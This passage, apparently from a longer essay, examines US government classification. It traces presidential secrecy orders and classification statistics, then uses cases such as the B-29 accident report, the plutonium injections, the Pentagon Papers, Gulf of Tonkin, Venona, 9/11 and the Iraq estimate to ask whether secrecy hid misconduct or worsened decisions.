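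These markings remained a military matter until 1940, when Roosevelt issued the first presidential order on them. He relied on a 1938 law that protected photographs, drawings and maps of military installations and equipment, but his order covered all official military and naval books, reports, plans and contracts that carried a secrecy marking. The Congressional Research Service found nothing in the law's legislative history to suggest that Congress expected it to be used this way. In 1942 the Office of War Information, which closed when the war ended, extended a common set of markings to civilian agencies.

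Truman made the civilian system permanent. His 1951 order applied to every executive department and agency in peacetime, and it based classification on "national security," a broader term than "national defense," which earlier orders had used. It also required extracts and paraphrases of a classified document to keep that document's marking unless the classifying authority agreed otherwise or the agency making the extract knew that the passage did not need it.

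If secrecy only ever grew, each later order should have widened the rules further. Most narrowed them, as Quist, the Congressional Research Service, and Goitein and Shapiro show:

| Order | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower, 1953 | Took original authority from 28 bodies, limited it to the head at 17 others, and ended the lowest level, Restricted | Narrower |
| Nixon, 1972 | Took Top Secret authority from 31 bodies and banned classifying to hide error or embarrassment, but added foreign relations as a ground | Mostly narrower |
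| Carter, 1978 | Favored less secrecy in cases of doubt and required "identifiable" damage | Narrower |
| Reagan, 1982 | Required protection in cases of doubt until an official decided, and dropped "identifiable" | Wider |
| Clinton, 1995 | Barred classification in cases of significant doubt and introduced automatic declassification at 25 years | Narrower |
| George W. Bush, 2003 | Removed the rule on doubt, added infrastructure as a subject, and made it easier to reclassify released records | Wider |
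| Obama, 2009 | Restored the rule on doubt and barred indefinite classification | Narrower |

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, original classification rose by about a third, from 260,678 decisions in fiscal year 2001 (ISOO, *Report to the President*) to 351,150 in 2004 (ISOO, *Report to the President 2004*). Derivative decisions fell by half over the same three years, according to the same reports, then reached more than 92 million by 2011. Swings that large are probably due in large part to changes in counting, and ISOO itself has described the derivative figures as "problematic" to collect and analyze. Officials fairly clearly created more new secrets after 2001, but it is much less certain how much the total volume of classified documents grew.

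### Is growth inevitable?

The 1990s offer evidence against the idea that secrecy grows whatever governments do. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) counted about 2 million original classification decisions in 1987, and its *Fiscal Year 1995 Report to the President* counted 167,840. Even if the counting method changed, a fall of more than 90 percent is hard to explain as an error.

The government also released old secrets. Moynihan wrote in a 1998 book that the secrecy system showed "no sign of receding." In *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Aftergood replied that the government had declassified 400 million pages in two years, about a fifth of the backlog. The Energy Department had released some 70 categories of information that the Atomic Energy Act had restricted. Much of this effort began inside the executive branch,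 though lawsuits and advocacy groups helped. But majorities in both houses of Congress opposed releasing the intelligence budget total in 1997, and in 1998 Congress suspended automatic declassification for at least several months. This fits poorly with Weber's picture of officials guarding secrets from a parliament that wants them.

A government can sharply reduce the number of new secrets and still produce tens of millions of classified documents a year, because its staff keep copying old secrets into new documents. In 2016, the Federation of American Scientists reported 39,240 original classification decisions, the kind that create new secrets. This was the lowest total since record-keeping began in 1980, down from more than 230,000 a year a decade earlier. The Federation judged that the fall was probably real, provided the errors in the data had stayed about the same. Yet the cost of the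 system reached a record that year. The National Coalition for History put derivative decisions, which classify documents that reuse existing secrets, at about 52.8 million in fiscal year 2015, or nearly 1,000 for each original decision that year.

The record fits a tendency toward secrecy better than a law that secrecy always grows. Secrecy can fall when a president, a court or the end of a war pushes hard enough, but a tendency implies that officials will otherwise lean toward secrecy, even under rules that favor openness. The Justice Department officials who told inspectors they would most likely classify when in doubt are good evidence for this, because the order in force required the opposite.

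The main alternative to explaining secrecy by officials' incentives is that it grows in response to danger. *Democracy in the Dark*, a history of government secrecy, describes change "in both directions" and finds that wars and crises spur its growth most consistently. The expansions of 1917, 1940, 1951 and 2001 fit this pattern, since all came in years of war, approaching war or attack. Presidents also deliberately chose the expansions of 1951, 1982 and 2003, so officials' incentives cannot be the whole cause. But danger explains the timing of the large expansions better than it explains why officials classify details such as wedding customs. In 2006, an American diplomat who attended a wedding in Dagestan, in southern Russia, marked as Confidential a paragraph about which family holds a reception on which day.

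If secrecy grows because of incentives, that growth should slow or reverse when the incentives change, and Aftergood argues that this happened with the intelligence budget. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended publishing the budget total, arguing that disclosure would give the executive branch better control over intelligence. Publication resumed in 2007. By 2012 the government was releasing the totals for both the national and the military intelligence programs. It was also releasing the amounts requested for the following year, although Tenet had sworn that disclosing that kind of figure would cause damage.

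## Has secrecy hidden error and misconduct?

American officials have kept accidents, unethical experiments and intelligence mistakes secret, sometimes for half a century. Their motives are harder to prove. Suppose the Army refuses to release its report on a helicopter crash. The public can't tell why from the refusal alone. The commander may want to hide that he ignored a failed inspection. Perhaps nobody broke a rule, but the report makes the Army look careless and withholding it avoids embarrassment. Or the report may reveal the helicopter's range, and the officer who refuses may sincerely fear that an enemy could use it.

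Releasing the report would not necessarily reveal the motive. If it described the failed inspection, readers would know that secrecy had hidden wrongdoing, but the officer might have been thinking only of the range. If it contained nothing sensitive, the officer might have been cautious and mistaken. To establish the motive, historians need evidence of what officials thought at the time, such as an internal memo. The amount of such evidence varies greatly across the five cases below.

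### The B-29 accident report

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire in flight and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Air Force withheld both, according to *Herring v. United States* (2005), a later opinion by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court.

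Thomas Finletter, the secretary of the Air Force, swore that the plane had been on a confidential mission with confidential equipment. He objected to disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance." Reginald Harmon, the service's top military lawyer, swore that release would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge wanted to read the documents himself. When the government declined to produce them, he treated its negligence as proven and awarded the widows damages. In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds*, the decision that set the rules for withholding military secrets from courts. The widows then settled without any judge in the suit having read the report. They received 75 percent of the award, $50,000 less than they had won, according to a petition described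 in Inside the Air Force (2003).

In early 2000, about 52 years after the crash, Judith Palya Loether, a daughter of one of the engineers, discovered online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and she ordered this one. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report described the negligence that caused the crash and mentioned "secret electronic gear" without giving details.

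The families sued to recover the rest of the award, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the courts, and lost. The Third Circuit required proof of an intentional fraud by an officer of the court, directed at the court itself, that had in fact deceived it. Because the families were alleging false oaths, they also had to show that the statements had no truthful interpretation. The dispute was over what "its" referred to in Finletter's statement. The report contained information about the workings of the B-29 but almost nothing about the equipment, so the oath was misleading if he meant the equipment and defensible if he meant the airplane. The judges thought the airplane was the more natural reading, and the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s.

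This ruling is weaker evidence of innocence than it may seem, because the judges decided what the words could mean and dismissed the case without hearing evidence of what Finletter and Harmon knew or intended. Still, it is plausible that officials withheld the report out of honest caution. The report named the electronics squadron running the project and revealed that the mission needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. The court observed that nobody could say with certainty, fifty years later, which small facts would have interested a Soviet spy. The Air Force had also offered to let the widows question the surviving crew members about everything except classified matters, which would be odd if officials were trying to hide the cause of the fire. But the Air Force was defending a suit for damages and had a financial reason to withhold proof of its negligence. The evidence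 shows that secrecy hid an error, but it does not show why the Air Force withheld the report.

### The plutonium injections

During the 1940s, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into patients to study how the body distributes and excretes it. They did not expect the injections to help the patients. In December 1946 the project's deputy medical director, Hymer Friedell, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because it disclosed no more than the classification guide allowed. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project's work on January 1, 1947, reversed his recommendation, and its officials gave their reasons only to one another.

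A declassification officer wrote on February 28 that the report's "coldly scientific" tone would have a very poor effect on the public and that the experiments might lead to "a devastating lawsuit." *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of the 1995 report by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes the comment at length. On April 17 the commission made this reasoning a general instruction in a memo telling its Oak Ridge office to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" (transcribed by the blogger Valtin, 2012). In May H. A. Fidler, to whose attention the memo had been sent, noted in his files that experiments in which researchers intentionally put materials into the human body needed to stay secret.

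In July the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported that the directors of its biology and health divisions, who knew the work, believed releasing the injection reports would not harm the national interest. The commission still refused to release them, on the grounds that the injections had not been for treatment.

A fuller report followed in 1950, and its data became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. The officials' reasons stayed hidden for much longer. The committee of fourteen private citizens began work in 1994, during an Energy Department drive for openness, and drew on a formerly classified document that had recently turned up at Oak Ridge. It reported 48 years after the officer's comment.

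The officials said themselves that they wanted to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. The committee concluded that their reasons were not directly related to national security, and the record contains almost no evidence that they acted out of honest caution about military secrets.

The evidence that the commission was hiding wrongdoing is strong but less direct. In April 1947, the month of the memo, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, set conditions for human experiments. Researchers had to expect a possible benefit to the patient, and two doctors had to certify that the patient understood and was willing. All 17 injections carried out before Wilson's letters failed both conditions, so the commission was hiding conduct that broke the standard it was adopting, though it adopted that standard after the injections. The declassification officer also thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted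 without consent. However, the committee found no documents that the commission could have relied on to prove consent, and it noted that the officer may have worded the remark carefully to protect the agency in a later lawsuit.

### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, commissioned a history of American involvement in Southeast Asia since 1945. Its 47 volumes, finished in January 1969, were marked "Top Secret-Sensitive." Daniel Ellsberg, who had helped write the study, leaked most of it to the press, and the New York Times began publishing excerpts on June 13, 1971. The Nixon administration sued to stop the newspaper.

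Solicitor General Erwin Griswold argued to the Supreme Court that further publication would pose a "grave and immediate danger to the security of the United States." He also filed a secret brief with 11 specific objections. The Court ruled against the government, six to three, on June 30.

The published volumes described air strikes over Laos and other offensive actions that the government had taken before telling the public, while President Johnson's administration was promising not to widen the war. Griswold later changed his mind about the danger. In a Washington Post article, he acknowledged that publication had not threatened the government and advised the public to be skeptical of official demands for secrecy, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Erwin Griswold*. Ben Bradlee, who edited the Post during the case, told the Academy of Achievement that the acknowledgment came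 18 years after the ruling.

If Griswold's assurance in 1971 was unreliable, his later one needs checking too. He had gained the advantage of hindsight, though, and he was admitting a mistake. The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* compares his 11 objections with the declassified text, and most of them look weak:

- Several objections concerned four volumes of diplomatic history that Ellsberg had deliberately kept out of the leak, because he feared that releasing them would give the administration an excuse to halt peace talks. The government told the courts that it did not know exactly which parts had leaked.
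- Griswold warned that the study named CIA agents still active in the region. Almost all the CIA officers it identified were publicly known officials such as Allen Dulles, and the one clandestine officer had left the agency by 1971.
- He objected to the release of allied contingency plans for Laos. The plans dated from 1961, and the government later printed them in full in its own edition.
- He feared that disclosures would harm negotiations to free American prisoners of war. The diplomatic volumes, more than a thousand pages long, mentioned prisoners eight times.

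The Archive campaigns for openness, and some of its rebuttals are guesses. For instance, when Griswold argued that publishing the diplomatic volumes would slow the American withdrawal from Vietnam, the Archive replied that publication might equally have sped it up. Its comparisons of the text are stronger because anyone can check them.

*The Pentagon Papers Case* (Rudenstine, 1991) concludes that substantial security concerns contributed to the Nixon administration's lawsuit to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, and that the administration did not invent the danger to punish a hostile press, although some officials soon came to see the suit as a weapon against the press. The paper draws on notes by Nixon's aides and court papers that had been sealed for years. On the first morning, Nixon told his aide H. R. Haldeman that the story "doesn't hurt us," since it mainly embarrassed Presidents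 Kennedy and Johnson, and that the administration should keep out of it. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, challenged that decision the same afternoon. The administration also came close to conceding in court that it could declassify much of the study, but it wanted 45 to 90 days to review the 2.5 million words.

The evidence therefore supports the view that honest caution, along with poor judgment about what was dangerous, was one motive for the lawsuit. It does not show why the Pentagon had marked the entire history Top Secret. Griswold's later view also does not apply to every leak. Schoenfeld (2010) argues that governments often need secrecy to defend a nation, and cites press disclosures about the monitoring of terrorist finances and Pentagon plans for Afghanistan. Those leaks concerned current operations and decisions, while the Pentagon Papers stopped in 1968.

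### The Gulf of Tonkin signals

North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin on August 2, 1964. Two days later, the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes in response, and on August 7 Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, had supplied intelligence that seemed to confirm the second attack.

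In early 2001 Robert Hanyok, a historian at the agency, reexamined the intercepted messages in an article for its classified journal. The agency kept the article secret for nearly five years. Its spokesman, Don Weber, said the agency had delayed release because it preferred to give the public "a more contextual perspective," and that staff had been working to declassify the original messages along with the article (Shrader, 2005, *Classified article in journal raises questions on Vietnam War*).

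An unnamed intelligence official gave the New York Times a different explanation. Agency historians had been pressing for release since 2002, he said, but by 2003 senior officials feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence used to justify the invasion of Iraq. Scott Shane reported this in the newspaper on October 31, 2005, in an article that Açık Radyo reposted as *Vietnam Study, Casting Doubts, Remains Secret*. NSA's page for the documents, *Gulf of Tonkin*, says the agency released Hanyok's work on November 30, which was 41 years after the reported attack.

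In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok concluded that "no attack happened" on the night of August 4, 1964. The North Vietnamese navy had been salvaging two boats damaged on August 2. He found 122 relevant intelligence reports and translations, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had based its official version on 15. The summaries NSA staff wrote after the event left out nearly 90 percent of the available signals evidence.

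One translation had an especially large effect. A listening post in the Philippines translated a North Vietnamese message as saying that the navy had "sacrificed two comrades," but the agency's version was "two boats." At about 4 p.m. Washington time on August 4, McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, were still discussing whether there had been any attack. About 90 minutes later, Sharp told McNamara that the North Vietnamese had reported losing two ships, and McNamara let the air strikes proceed. In another call, Sharp said the message "pins it down better than anything so far." Hanyok (2006) gives this account in *A Response to “The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling”*, a defense of his article against a colleague.

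In *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the NSA's policy director, accepted that there had been no attack but denied that anyone had skewed the intelligence. He pointed out that analysts had believed the sailors' reports, that the agency had distributed its own reports widely, and that Johnson had learned of the doubt over whether a Vietnamese message said "comrades" or "boats." The missing Vietnamese text of that message could have been among the papers the agency routinely destroyed.

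Hanyok answered that the missing items were formal reports and their attachments, which the agency normally kept, and that copies of similar items had survived. He also described how analysts handled a report that the boats supposedly preparing to attack could not do so, including at least one that could not start its engines. The analysts attributed the attack to unidentified craft from a base some 70 miles from the scene, though no intercepted message supported this. Hanyok conceded that he had no single piece of conclusive evidence, but he judged the mishandling "most likely deliberate."

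The files show a serious error and selective reporting. They make deliberate distortion likely but don't prove it. If the distortion was deliberate, the reason is disputed. Hanyok's article attributes the selective reporting to a wish to support the Navy's claim, and he ruled out a conspiracy at all levels. Shane's sources said Hanyok believed midlevel officers were covering up their own earlier mistakes.

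The evidence suggests that embarrassment was the reason for the later delay, but it comes from an anonymous official and from similar accounts that other officials gave to Matthew Aid, a historian who had requested the article in 2004. Weber's explanation has some support. The agency released more than 140 documents with the article, according to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), and its staff probably could not have prepared them all in the month after Shane's story. But preparing documents in 2005 does not explain why the historians' request stalled in 2002 and 2003.

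### The prisoner-of-war files

Senator John Kerry served on a Senate committee that investigated the fate of American prisoners of war and missing servicemen, and its members read thousands of classified documents. In June 1993, as another Senate panel approved the bill that created the Moynihan Commission, Kerry said that no more than "a hundred, or a couple of hundred, pages" still mattered as secrets. He said officials had more often than not classified the documents, or kept them classified, "to hide negative political information, not secrets." Moynihan quoted him in the foreword to the commission's report.

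This case has the weakest evidence of the five. In the remark, Kerry did not identify the documents, the reasons given for classifying them or the years they had been secret, so nobody can calculate the delay or check the contents against his claim. He compared a number of pages with a number of documents, so his figures do not yield a percentage. He was also speaking in support of a bill to study excessive secrecy.

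He had read the files, however, so he could judge directly whether only a few pages still mattered. His claim that officials wanted to hide political information is about their motives, which he may have inferred from the files' contents. He was describing embarrassment, since political information can be damaging without revealing any wrongdoing. His statement is evidence only that a senator with access to the files believed embarrassment was the usual motive.

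### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

A defender of classification could accept all of this and reply that only scandals become famous. This objection is correct about rates, because five famous cases are compatible with very different rates of misuse. Officials classified 14 million items in 2003. If they had misused secrecy for one in a million of those items, that year alone would have produced 14 cases, and a few decades at that pace would have produced far more than five scandals. If they had misused it for one in a hundred, that year would have produced 140,000 cases.

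The selection also hides misuse, because misuse that stays concealed never becomes a known case. Loether found the accident report because her father had died in the crash and she went looking for records. The plutonium officials' comments came to light after a president appointed a committee to search for such experiments. Hanyok had access to secret archives, and his article became public after a determined requester went to a newspaper. A file is much less likely to become known if no relative, official inquiry or historian looks for it.

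Proof of motive is even rarer, since it usually depends on somebody having written the motive down. Officials in 1947 put their fear of lawsuits on paper, but later officials may be more careful. In the 1990s, when a Senate committee asked about an unwritten decision on arms shipments to Bosnia, the deputy secretary of state explained that officials keep sensitive deliberations off paper partly because written records tend to become public. An estimate based on surviving memos could therefore be too low, though one based on newspaper scandals could be too high.

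Kerry's committee came closest to avoiding this problem because it read a large body of files on one subject instead of picking out scandals. If its staff had recorded a judgment on every document, with a second reader checking a sample, they could have calculated how often secrecy hid error or misconduct in those files. Even that rate would not apply to the whole government, because the fate of missing servicemen was an unusually sensitive political subject.

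### What the cases do prove

The plutonium records prove that American officials have used classification to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, though such cases can't show how often this happens. The agency's own staff wrote down this motive, and the official committee that studied the records accepted that it was the real one.

Presidential orders now ban classifying information to hide error or misconduct, but Nixon's order introduced the ban in 1972, after most of these decisions. By then the Air Force had refused to hand over its accident report, the Atomic Energy Commission had hidden the injections and the Pentagon had marked its history Top Secret. Only later events can show whether the ban worked. The 1947 comment about a "devastating lawsuit" stayed hidden for more than twenty years after the ban took effect. If Kerry and Shane's source were right, officials were still withholding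 records for political reasons in the early 1990s and in 2003. The evidence for these later cases is weaker than for 1947, but it is enough to show that the ban did not reliably prevent concealment.

Part of the reason is that the ban depends on an official's motive. A document can stay secret for decades after the official who wanted to hide it has retired, because nobody reviews it. By then nobody may have the forbidden motive, but the error is still hidden.

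The cases also show that insiders' assurances were unreliable, even when senior people gave them in formal settings. Finletter and Harmon's sworn statements kept the accident report from a judge, although it contained little about the secret equipment. Griswold warned the Supreme Court of a grave danger that he later acknowledged had not materialized. In 1968 McNamara told senators that the intelligence on the second Tonkin attack was "unimpeachable," but in 1972 the NSA's deputy director told a Senate aide that the key message might refer to the attack on August 2. None of these men necessarily lied. McNamara told Shane he had never learned that anyone might have altered the intelligence, and Griswold was arguing a case that the courts settled in about two weeks.

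Even an honest assurance of harm can be almost useless as evidence if officials give it as readily for harmless files as for dangerous ones. Suppose a court is considering 200 withheld files, half of them dangerous to release. Officials swear that release would cause harm for 95 of the 100 dangerous files and 90 of the 100 harmless ones. Only 51 percent of the 185 files with an oath are dangerous, so the judge learns almost nothing from the oath. If officials swore to harm for only 10 of the harmless files, 95 of the 105 files with an oath would be dangerous, and the oath would be right about 90 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and we can't tell from the five cases which scenario is closer to the truth. A judge can find out by reading some of the files, as the trial judge in the B-29 case had proposed to do.

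## Does secrecy lead the people inside it to worse decisions?

In his 1998 book, Moynihan argued that secrecy in the name of national security had put "that very security in harm's way," as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology. Hiding a fact from the public usually hides it from most of the government as well, because the need-to-know rule restricts each secret to a few people. An official may then decide badly for lack of a fact that a colleague has. Officials who see a secret may trust it too much, or never hear the criticism an outsider would have made. One way to judge whether secrecy caused a failure is to ask whether the same people would have acted differently if they had shared the information, and whether that would have changed the outcome.

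### Venona and President Truman

In February 1943 Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence ordered codebreakers to study Soviet diplomatic cables because he had heard rumors that Stalin was negotiating a separate peace with Germany. The Soviet code would have been unbreakable if clerks had used each sheet of the key only once, but they had reused some. The Army could not read the first messages until 1946, after the war had ended, and the cables turned out to be about spying. Haynes and Klehr (2017) recount in *Venona* that the messages eventually revealed 349 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, but the Americans could identify fewer than half of them.

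Moynihan concluded that nobody told President Truman about the cables. His main evidence was an FBI memo of October 18, 1949. Admiral Earl Stone, who had just taken charge of military codebreaking, wanted to inform Truman and the director of the CIA. Clarke, by then a general, objected. He reported that General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with him and would "personally assume the responsibility" of telling the president if the contents required it. The memo is good evidence that Bradley kept the decision for himself, but not that he never told Truman.

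Aftergood found a complication in the same batch of FBI papers. In October 1950 a decoded cable led to the identification of Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, as a Soviet spy. The FBI sent the finding to Truman's intelligence adviser, Admiral Sidney Souers, "in a carefully paraphrased form." In *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, CIA deputy historian Michael Warner reported finding no copy of the message at the Truman Library. He doubted that Souers would have raised it in early November, when Truman was dealing with the Korean War, an election and an armed attack on the house where he was staying. Warner thought it more likely that Truman never heard about the cables on White than that he heard and ignored them.

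The historians Jerrold and Leona Schecter reject Moynihan's account. In their version, which Robert Novak describes in the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* (2003), Clarke told Truman about the decoded messages in June 1945, Truman said it sounded "like a fairy story," and in February 1948 Bradley took on the job of keeping Truman informed. White House records confirm that Clarke met Truman on June 4, 1945, but everything else comes from Oliver Kirby, a former Army codebreaker who never spoke to Truman. Kirby said Clarke described messages that revealed massive Soviet spying, but *Secrecy* dates the codebreakers' first success with such a message to December 20, 1946, about 18 months after the meeting.

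Haynes and Klehr take a middle position that fits the documents best. They think Truman received much of the substance through FBI, Justice Department and CIA reports, but did not know that it came from Soviet cables. This mattered because Truman distrusted FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and suspected him of exaggerating, so he could not tell a finding based on Soviet cables from another of Hoover's allegations. If Truman's aides had known the source, Haynes and Klehr argue, they would hardly have considered prosecuting Whittaker Chambers for perjury or trying to discredit Elizabeth Bentley. Both were former Soviet couriers who had named American officials as spies, and the cables supported them.

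Still, the cables came too late to prevent some of Truman's mistakes. He dismissed the charges against White as a "red herring" in 1948, but the FBI reported the decoded evidence against White in October 1950, two years after White's death. Haynes and Klehr credit the cables with helping to persuade Truman to start screening federal employees for loyalty in March 1947. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, a critical review of their book, says they offer no proof. The dates support the review, since the Army did not tell the FBI that it had decoded cables until August or September 1947.

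### The argument over Soviet spies

Soviet intelligence learned about Venona long before the American public did. William Weisband, who worked for the Army's codebreaking agency, told the Soviets in 1948, and US officials discovered this in 1950. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent, received Venona material from 1949 as the British liaison officer in Washington. The American public first heard of the project in 1986, from a book by a former FBI agent, and the government released about 2,900 messages in 1995 and 1996.

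The secrecy did clear harm in the case of Theodore Hall, a young physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. By 1950 the Army and the FBI knew he had been a Soviet source, but he admitted nothing under questioning. The government's only direct evidence was the cables, which it would not reveal in court, so it never prosecuted him.

Other costs are harder to establish. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Haynes and Klehr believe that publishing the Venona cables would have prevented a forty-year campaign to prove the couple innocent, and would probably have saved their lives. The cables suggest that Ethel was only an accessory, and they reveal other atomic spies who were probably more valuable than the one Julius had recruited. It is plausible that publication would have prevented the campaign, but the claim that it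 would have saved the couple depends on guessing how a court would have behaved. Haynes and Klehr assume that prosecutors asked for the death penalty, while *Secrecy* attributes it to the judge alone.

Secrecy also made it harder for the public to judge Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations. He and his allies mixed accurate charges against White and the diplomat Alger Hiss with false ones against Dean Acheson and George Marshall, who had both served as secretary of state. The cables contained nothing against Acheson or Marshall. Without access to the cables, some Americans believed everything McCarthy alleged and others rejected all of it. By the 1980s, according to Haynes and Klehr, many commentators and perhaps most academic historians thought Soviet spying had been minor.

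Publishing the decoded Soviet cables might not have settled the argument. *Secrecy* predicts that critics would have called them forgeries, and notes that release would have incriminated people whom no jury had convicted. Officials also had a reason to stay silent even after 1950, because the Soviets knew that Americans were reading their cables but not which ones. But the names had already passed from security officials to members of Congress and then to journalists, so the public got the accusations without the evidence needed to check them.

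### The lead that did not reach the FBI's agents

The 9/11 Commission (2004) concluded that security rules "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation." Compartmentation means dividing secrets among separate channels, so that even people with clearances see only some of them. The commission blamed the need-to-know rule in particular, because it assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information.

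Its best example is Khalid al Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, whom the CIA tracked to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. The agency knew he had an American visa, and that March it learned that his companion Nawaf al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI agents investigating the October 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, an al Qaeda attack, did not know this.

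On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst from headquarters and a CIA analyst met those agents in New York and showed them surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The agents asked why the pictures had been taken and where the rest were. The FBI analyst had read National Security Agency reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents knew from an earlier case. The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she did not mention them. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and Hazmi's flight. He later said that he was not authorized to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information, and nobody at the meeting asked what he knew. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

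In late August another analyst found the old cables, and the FBI began looking for him. An agent on the Cole case wanted to join the search, but the headquarters analyst told him that the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations prevented it, and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die." The FBI gave the search to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to start.

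The rules did not require any of this. The 9/11 Commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood them. The National Security Agency had approved passing its information to the agent, and he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case. The analyst followed restrictions more strictly than necessary, as anyone would expect when sharing was punished more harshly than withholding. The failure is evidence against compartmentation and confusing rules, not against classification itself, because it was reasonable to classify the intercepts and the agents who needed them worked for the government.

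Other failures had little to do with secrecy. Several people at the CIA opened the March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight and did nothing. The National Security Agency could have identified Hazmi from its own database, but it waited for someone to ask. The commission doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist would have prevented the attacks by itself, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the country. But it thought that detaining them could have derailed the plot.

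More openness might also have helped in the case of Zacarias Moussaoui. Immigration officers arrested him in August 2001 in Minnesota, where he had been taking lessons on a Boeing 747 simulator despite knowing little about flying. FBI headquarters told the Minnesota agents not to give the aviation regulator their full report. The 9/11 Commission thought that publicity about the arrest and a possible hijacking might have derailed the plot, although that is a guess about how al Qaeda would have reacted.

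### The two versions of the Iraq estimate

In October 2002, a week before Congress was due to vote on using force against Iraq, the CIA published a paper on Iraqi weapons. It gave the public a version of a classified National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint judgment on the subject. In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts. They found that the words "we judge" or "we assess" had disappeared from five key findings, turning opinions into facts. The main differences included these:

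| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production | Analysts assessed that it had resumed | Stated as fact that it had resumed |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, with little specific information | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies linked them to a nuclear program, but the Energy Department thought they probably had another use | Most specialists linked them to a nuclear program and some disagreed, with no agency named |
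| Attacks on the United States | Likely only if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Left out, but a new phrase raised possible biological attacks on "the US Homeland" |

Senate investigators asked why the qualifying words had been removed from the paper, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. The official in charge told them it was a matter of style, because the paper might have appeared without a named author and "we" would then have referred to nobody. That explains why "we" was removed but not why the expressions of doubt were, since a 1998 public paper on the same subject had mostly avoided "we" and still kept words such as "probably." Officials had a better reason for hiding the disagreement over the tubes. If Iraq learned that some American experts thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, it could use that as a cover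 story.

Some of the changes made Iraq look less dangerous. For instance, the public paper left out a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons. The paper also began as a separate document, started in May 2002 after a White House meeting, and the National Security Archive points out that a July draft predates the estimate it supposedly summarized. Officials later inserted the estimate's main judgments, so the doubts may have been lost as much through careless merging or a wish to persuade as through any decision about secrecy.

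Classification made the changes hard to detect. Officials could publish the conclusions and keep the doubts secret, and outsiders could not compare the texts until the White House released part of the estimate in July 2003, after the invasion. The National Security Archive obtained a further release in June 2004.

But the insiders were also wrong. The classified estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which nobody found after the war. It also overstated the agencies' agreement about the tubes. Of the four agencies that analyzed all the available intelligence, two linked the tubes to a nuclear program and two did not. The estimate reached "most agencies" by counting two others whose main job was collecting intelligence. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, some later government reports dropped the State Department's dissent over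 claims that Iraq had sought uranium abroad.

### Do people trust secret information too much?

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested whether people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. In one experiment, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In another, participants read documents presented as the work of the State Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and rated them relatively higher in quality when they were secret. The researchers also reported in The New York Times (*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*) that people thought decisions wiser when the same supporting information was labeled secret.

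Because the information was otherwise identical, the label must have caused the difference. Relying on the label is sometimes reasonable, since some secret information is better than what is public. A decoded cable, for example, is better evidence than a newspaper's guess. But the label becomes a poor guide when officials also put it on trivia, so overclassification should make relying on it more harmful.

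The effect matters more the more extra weight officials give to secret information. Suppose an official has a public poll that puts a foreign leader's support at 70 percent and a secret informant's report that puts it at 30 percent, and the two are equally reliable. Giving them equal weight produces an estimate of 50 percent. Counting the secret report twice gives (70 + 2 × 30) / 3 = 43 percent, and counting it four times gives 38 percent. The experiments show which way a secret label shifts people's judgments, but not how much it shifts those of officials who handle secrets every day, who may have learned to discount the label or may trust it even more.

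Related research suggests the same conclusion but does not repeat the test. In *Unnamed but Reassuring*, two survey experiments on nationally representative samples found that messages from anonymous officials could increase support for covert action compared with messages from named ones.

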